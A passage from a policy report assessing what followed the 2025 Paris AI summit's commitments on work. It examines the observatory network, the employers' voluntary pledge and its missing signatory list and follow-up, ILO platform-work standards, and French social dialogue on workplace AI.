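| Institute for the Future of Work | United Kingdom | Foundations, government departments and public research funds | Effects of workplace technology on quality of life |
| Obvia | Canada | Quebec's public research funds | A project with 12 trade unions to help them deal with AI |
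| AI Institute of the LNCC | Brazil | Science ministry | Effects of generative AI on the Brazilian labour market |
| AI Social Impact Lab, NASK | Poland | Digital affairs ministry | An index of how exposed jobs are to generative AI, made with the ILO |

Kumar says all five have been involved since February 2024, but she also says the Polish lab launched in early 2025, so one of the dates may be wrong.

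She contrasts the labs with initiatives such as the network of observatories, which often take a "top-down approach" and mainly produce consolidated statistics. The labs want to work from the bottom up, through interviews, observation and case studies. For example, a national survey might find that 40% of hospitals use software to draw up rotas. A researcher who spends a month on one ward might find that the nurses quietly swap half their shifts by phone because the software takes no account of childcare. The survey cannot reveal this, but the researcher could not tell from one ward how many other hospitals have the same problem.

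The division is less neat in practice, since the Polish lab's index, developed with the ILO, is a global statistical measure, and the British institute also builds indexes and analyses large datasets. But the labs add the experience of employees who are not managers, which official statistics tend to miss. Kumar found in her review that little of the research follows how AI changes a workplace over time, or compares regions and industries.

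Her report, the labs' annual report for 2025, mainly describes what each lab already does, including its subjects, methods and partners. The studies it mentions are those of individual labs, and it presents no joint research by all five. The labs told her that they were short of resources and staff capacity and had difficulty finding international partners. Several had trouble getting public and private organisations to take part in research, and some struggled to secure lasting funding. None of the first five labs is in Africa or Asia, and for 2026 the labs planned to recruit new ones, particularly from underrepresented continents.

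### One year on

The labour ministry gave the network much more time at its second conference, on 11 February 2026, than it gave the observatories at the first. The French Social Ministries' *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), the programme for the day, lists a session of an hour and three quarters on the network alone. Sher Verick of the ILO was to report on the network's first year. Officials from Germany, Britain, Italy and Brazil were then to present their findings, along with three French speakers, one of whom represented the labs. Italy and Brazil had not been in the 2025 session on observatories, which suggests the network had grown a little. Brazil was the only country in the session from outside Europe, so the third aim, on the digital divide, was still far from being met.

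Earlier that morning, the OECD presented a study of generative AI in small and medium-sized companies, the ILO one on AI in human resources, and the European Commission's research centre one on digital monitoring and algorithmic management. These are useful subjects for an observatory, but the programme does not credit any of the studies to the network.

Unions and employers also had more time to speak. Ten of their representatives shared a two-hour session, which gave each about twice as long as the speakers had in 2025. Force Ouvrière, one of the French confederations that took part, was still dissatisfied. In a statement the next day, *Sommet mondial sur l'IA en France*, the union asked whether there would finally be action. After a year of observation, it still demanded a French law and an EU directive on AI at work.

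The network's purpose is to share knowledge, but by December 2026 it did not appear to have published a report, a budget or a common method in its own name. This makes the network hard to judge from outside, because exchanges between officials and researchers may improve national surveys without leading to a joint publication.

Houngbo's 2026 report mentions the network in one sentence, as an example of the ILO's work with other institutions. When he describes how the ILO is building the evidence base, he mentions its own observatory and research instead. The ILO and OECD have produced a joint compendium on AI at work, but for the G7, whose members had asked them to report on countries' progress with the 2024 action plan. The Paris declaration includes no such request.

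A September 2026 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, suggests that a shared method is still some way off. The report, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), includes a draft resolution that an assembly committee adopted on 8 September. The resolution encourages the OECD to work with the ILO, unions and employers on a common framework for assessing AI's effects on work. The framework would distinguish systems that support workers from those that dictate the pace of their work or replace their judgement.

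The committee also wants a scorecard for comparing countries. It would include the share of organisations that involve workers when they introduce AI, the share of systems assessed for their effects on rights and working conditions, and the effects on pay, hours and health. The Paris network could usefully produce such a scorecard. The committee still thought the OECD needed to develop these tools after hearing evidence in December 2025 from Angelica Salvi Del Pero, the OECD adviser who knew the work well and was to chair the session on the network two months later.

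### The summit in India

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. Its ambassador to France was listed among the opening speakers at the labour ministry's conference on 11 February. But the New Delhi declaration of 19 February, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), did not repeat the commitment to the observatories. It deals with work under the heading "Human Capital", almost entirely as a matter of skills, covering AI literacy, vocational training and retraining. The participants "take note of" voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. The declaration contains nothing on social dialogue or working conditions.

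This time the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the text, along with 88 other countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Training is easy to agree on because governments can support it without taking a position on how much power employers should have over the use of AI. But the drafters may have had reasons other than winning US support for dropping the Paris language, since they organised the whole declaration around different themes and also left out the observatory on AI's energy use.

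The ILO wants work to have a larger place at future summits. Houngbo told his organisation's members that this would remain a priority, and mentioned the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027.

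## The employers' pledge and social dialogue

Neither the declaration nor the network of observatories places any duty on employers. Companies made their own promises in the employers' pledge. The pledge is voluntary, so its value depends on whether its signatories now treat their staff differently.

### What the companies promised

The pledge has six objectives: social dialogue; investment in skills; safety, health, autonomy and dignity; non-discrimination; workers' privacy; and productivity and inclusion, both inside companies and along their supply chains. Most of the clauses begin with verbs such as "promote", "support", "foster" and "encourage", so a company can satisfy them by doing very little. For example, paying for one talk on chatbots would arguably count as fostering investment in human capital.

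The clause on social dialogue is more demanding. It covers decisions on the "adoption, deployment and assessment" of AI systems and includes collective bargaining, which the Paris declaration leaves out. Workers' representatives should therefore have a say before the company chooses a system, while it introduces it and when it later judges the results. Signatories accepted, at least on paper, that AI is a subject for negotiation, but they did not promise to reach an agreement or to wait for one before introducing a system.

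Companies also promised to protect workers from "the misuse of digital surveillance" and to respect privacy and freedom of association when they collect data on staff and job applicants. But the pledge does not define misuse, and nobody is responsible for deciding what counts. For example, a delivery company might film its drivers all day and call it a safety measure, while the drivers consider it misuse.

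Under the pledge's most specific clause, signatories should require the providers of AI systems to respect global labour standards for everyone in the data supply chain, including living wages and safe workplaces. This covers "data enrichment", the labelling and checking that prepares data for training AI. The clause could help someone in Nairobi who labels violent images for a subcontractor, since a works council in France has no power over her employer. But the clause sets no figure or method for a living wage, although ILO members agreed on an international definition in 2024. In Labour 7's *Addressing global imbalances through social justice* (2026), the trade unions of the G7 countries urge governments to use that definition.

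Some other clauses promise too much. No company can "ensure AI eliminates biases in recruitment", and enforcing regulations is a job for inspectors and courts. The safety section mentions audits and certification involving stakeholders, but doesn't specify who would carry them out or how often.

### Who signed

More than 70 employers signed the pledge, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). There seems to be no public list of them. The French Ministry of Labour's English version ends with the heading "List of first signatories" and a note that the logos go there. The French version, the ministry's *Engagement (pledge) en faveur d'une IA digne de confiance* (2025), also omits the list.

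Web searches in English and French found no list either, and identified only one signatory by name, the French arm of the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. KPMG France says in *Pour une IA digne de confiance dans le monde du travail* that it joined 29 signatories from Impact AI, a business network. If UNI's total includes them, as many as two in five signatories came from this network.

Public sources therefore do not show whether any large AI developer signed, or which major employers declined. This is a particular problem for the clause on data workers. If the developers did not sign, their customers would have to impose the labour standards on them, and a customer such as a medium-sized insurer has little power over the company that sells it a chatbot.

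Publishing the names would not have been difficult. The European Commission lists the more than 230 companies that have signed the voluntary pledges of its AI Pact. A voluntary pledge works mainly through reputation, and employees cannot hold their employer to a promise if they don't know it made one.

### The follow-up

The companies agreed to measure their own progress. Each was to develop a framework for assessing its plans, and an international working group was to help by proposing a short list of indicators by September 2025. The companies' first self-assessments could then be combined and presented at the 2026 G7 summit in France.

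A useful indicator might have been the share of a company's AI systems on which it consulted staff representatives before buying. A company that had consulted on five of its 20 systems would have reported 25%, and everyone could have seen whether the figure rose the next year. But the companies would still have been assessing themselves, and a figure combining all of them could have hidden those with the lowest shares.

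The working group does not appear to have published any indicators. The same web searches found none, nor any self-assessments. The G7's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use* (2025), which the ILO and the OECD wrote in late September 2025 or later, mentions the pledge only as something France introduced at the summit. The labour ministry's anniversary conference in February 2026 included an hour on responsible AI in companies, with speakers from Schneider Electric, EDF and Sodexo, but the Ministères Sociaux programme lists nothing on the pledge.

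The G7 labour ministers met at the ILO's headquarters in Geneva on 9 June 2026, with France in the chair. Their communiqué (G7, 2026) covers AI only in relation to training. The ministers agreed to set up an online "G7 AI Training Hub", hosted by the OECD, so that members can compare public and private courses. They reaffirmed the 2024 action plan but did not mention the pledge. Their other results included a toolkit for identifying forced labour in the mining of critical minerals and a conference on labour mobility, planned for Paris on 14 December 2026.

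Unions and employers had negotiated two joint texts for the ministers, one on fair competition and one on extreme weather. Neither was about AI, and the ministers did not formally adopt them, according to TUAC's *Labour 7 calls on G7 leaders to back joint proposals* (2026). The leaders' summit followed at Évian on 15 to 17 June, and searches found no collective result of the pledge from that meeting. The working group may have met in private, and some companies may have measured their progress without publishing it. But the public follow-up seems to have lapsed, and the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

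### Does the pledge help?

UNI's Hoffman welcomed the pledge as a step towards AI that respects workers' rights and praised the first signatories. She called the pledge "not a replacement for regulation, but a complement" to public policy. She said that everyone now had to act on the commitments, especially by extending collective bargaining and investing in training.

There is a reasonable case for this view. A union negotiator at a company that has signed can cite the pledge and ask why management refuses to bargain over a new system, and the company might find it embarrassing to refuse. A pledge is also quicker to write than a law, and can apply to a multinational's offices in countries where the law gives workers no say.

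The argument against the pledge is that companies can break it with few consequences, because it has no penalties or outside checks. The companies most willing to sign are probably those that already negotiate with unions, so even if signatories treat their staff better than other companies do, the pledge may not be the reason. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after signing, alongside similar companies that did not sign, and outsiders cannot do this without a list of signatories.

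Before the summit, the CGT called for binding rules. Labour 7 now wants G7 governments to adopt binding due diligence, a legal duty on companies to find and deal with abuses in their supply chains. This duty would strengthen the clause on data workers, but Force Ouvrière complained in February 2026 that lawmakers were retreating on it.

The compendium for the G7 cites research by Doellgast and colleagues (2025), who found that strong laws and participation rights had helped workers' representatives negotiate over AI. This supports UNI's point that a pledge needs regulation alongside it, but gives less support to the idea that regulation needs a pledge. The critics have the stronger case so far, because the signatories have not shown publicly that anything has changed.

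### An example: software that scores employees

Suppose an insurance company in France with 800 employees has signed the pledge. It wants to buy software that analyses customers' calls and gives each agent a weekly score out of 100. Managers will use the scores to decide who needs coaching and, later, who gets a bonus.

| Issue | Under the pledge | Under French law |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff first | Promote dialogue on the decision, including through bargaining | Consult the works council before introducing technology that could significantly affect working conditions |
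| Expert advice | Support unions' expertise on AI | The council can call in an expert without first proving that the effects will be significant |
| Stress caused by scoring | Address risks to mental health, autonomy and dignity | Assess risks such as mental overload and isolation |
| If the company ignores this | No penalty | A court can suspend the software |

French law is stronger on almost every point. Its main limit is that the works council gives only an opinion when consulted, so the insurer can go ahead even if the council objects.

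The promise of bargaining could help here. The union might negotiate a cap on how much of the bonus depends on the score, and a right to have a person review the score. That right would be useful if the software marked an agent down because it misunderstood her accent. The compendium reports that 28% of managers in the OECD's survey of employers said it was unclear who was accountable when such tools got a decision wrong. Bargaining of this kind is realistic. In Italy, an agreement at the call-centre company Konecta sets ethical rules for the use of AI tools.

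If the insurer skipped the consultation, its staff representatives could ask a court to suspend the project. On 14 February 2025, three days after the summit, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, issued an urgent ruling suspending a company's introduction of new IT tools because the company had not respected the rights of its works council. *Le développement du dialogue social technologique en France* (2025), by Anact, France's national agency for improving working conditions, describes the order as a penalty for bypassing the council. The compendium also mentions a French ruling from that month, apparently the same one, as strengthening workers' rights to transparency about AI. UNI published a statement welcoming the pledge on the day of the order.

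However, many employers do not do what the law requires. Anact reports that companies do not always inform or consult their works councils about digital changes, let alone negotiate, and that councils often go without an expert. Some managers see the councils as an obstacle to adopting AI quickly and are tempted to bypass them. The pledge would therefore do some good in France even if it only persuaded signatories to follow the existing law.

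EU law will add some protection. The AI Act classes systems for managing staff as high-risk, which gives both the supplier and the employer duties. But Chagny (2025), a researcher at the French institute IRES, points out in *Règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* that the EU based the Act on its powers over the single market, not over social policy. The Act gives workers' representatives few rights of their own. Chagny thinks they can still use the information and training it requires. At the insurer, for instance, the works council could ask for the supplier's documentation before giving its opinion.

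### The OECD recommendation and the ILO

The pledge's preamble refers to a "forthcoming" OECD recommendation on AI in the labour market, which the organisation's ministers were due to adopt in 2025. There is no sign that they did. Neither the compendium, which the OECD helped to write later that year, nor the 2026 communiqué from the G7 labour ministers mentions such a recommendation, although the communiqué cites several earlier texts on AI. The signatories therefore seem to have relied on a standard that was not adopted on schedule, if at all.

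The ILO has gone further, but only for platform work. In June 2026 its annual conference adopted Convention 193 on decent work in the platform economy. IndustriALL (2026), a global federation of industrial unions, called it the first binding international standard for platform work, which supports more than 150 million people. According to eTrade for all (2026), the convention applies to all digital labour platforms and all their workers, whether or not national law treats them as employees.

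Algorithmic management was one of the disputed subjects. The digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026) reported that employers' representatives argued that "regulating technology" was outside the ILO's mandate, could hold back innovation and would intrude on commercial secrets. Governments including the United States supported them, but they failed to keep the subject out of the convention.

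A convention protects workers only where governments write it into national law, as Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) notes. The platform economy convention does not cover AI at work in general. If a platform's algorithm suspends a delivery rider, the rider is within its scope, but an insurance company's call agents are not, even if their software works similarly. The 2026 conference had no standard-setting item on AI as such, according to Digital Watch's *114th Session of the International Labour Conference*. The convention is still a useful precedent, because governments have now accepted that the ILO can set rules for management by algorithm.

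### Social dialogue in France

France already had a model for bargaining over AI. European unions and employers had signed framework agreements on digital change, in 2020 for companies and in 2022 for public administrations. Under the 2022 agreement, employers should involve workers' representatives closely and early when they introduce AI. The signatories left national organisations to put the agreements into practice, but Anact found that the French organisations had not done so, apart from a few pioneers such as the employers and unions of the social economy.

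At the labour ministry's conference in February 2025, all five French union confederations asked for talks on a national agreement covering every industry. The employers were divided. Medef saw the value of dialogue but was determined to avoid joint management. The CPME was willing to negotiate a non-binding agreement on method because it thought existing labour law was sufficient. The U2P preferred talks in each industry, to avoid a uniform approach. There was still no national agreement when Anact published its report in November 2025.

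Anact blames this partly on overloaded works councils that lack the resources to deal with another technical subject. Cyril Cosme, the ILO's director for France, adds in the report's preface that French social dialogue concentrates on pay, hours and social protection. Scoring software changes the organisation of work, which many people still regard as management's business.

The government's response has been modest. The labour minister announced a working group of officials, unions and employers, with researchers and experts. France reported that, by the time of the compendium, the group had produced a series of webinars.

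Anact supported seven trials of ways to discuss new technology at work. In one, IRES and four union organisations built a network of 80 people, about 80% of them from unions, and held five workshops. The participants wrote a manifesto, an introductory guide, a methods handbook and a draft agreement for future negotiators to adapt. They concluded that dialogue has to take place before, during and after an AI system is introduced, and that an organisation must be able to reverse its decision. At the insurance company, this would mean discussing the scores again after six months, with the option of switching the software off.

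In another trial, the innovation institute Matrice and an engineering school in Toulouse developed DiAG, a free online tool, between April and November 2023. Employees take a quiz about AI, work out which of their tasks it could automate and then discuss the results with colleagues. The developers found that companies lacked methods for holding such discussions. Small companies were especially hard to reach, because few have formal bodies for social dialogue.

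The other five trials covered:

- self-employed people who work through digital platforms;
- employers and staff in the social economy;
- small associations in Brittany;
- the effect of information systems on democracy within organisations;
- small organisations in Corsica and tourist offices in northern France.

The union-led trial and DiAG mostly produced guides, training and ways of running discussions. These could help a willing employer, including one that had signed the pledge and did not know where to start. Neither produced measurements of whether employees gained more influence over the technology they use. DiAG was also finished more than a year before the summit, so it cannot count as one of the summit's results.
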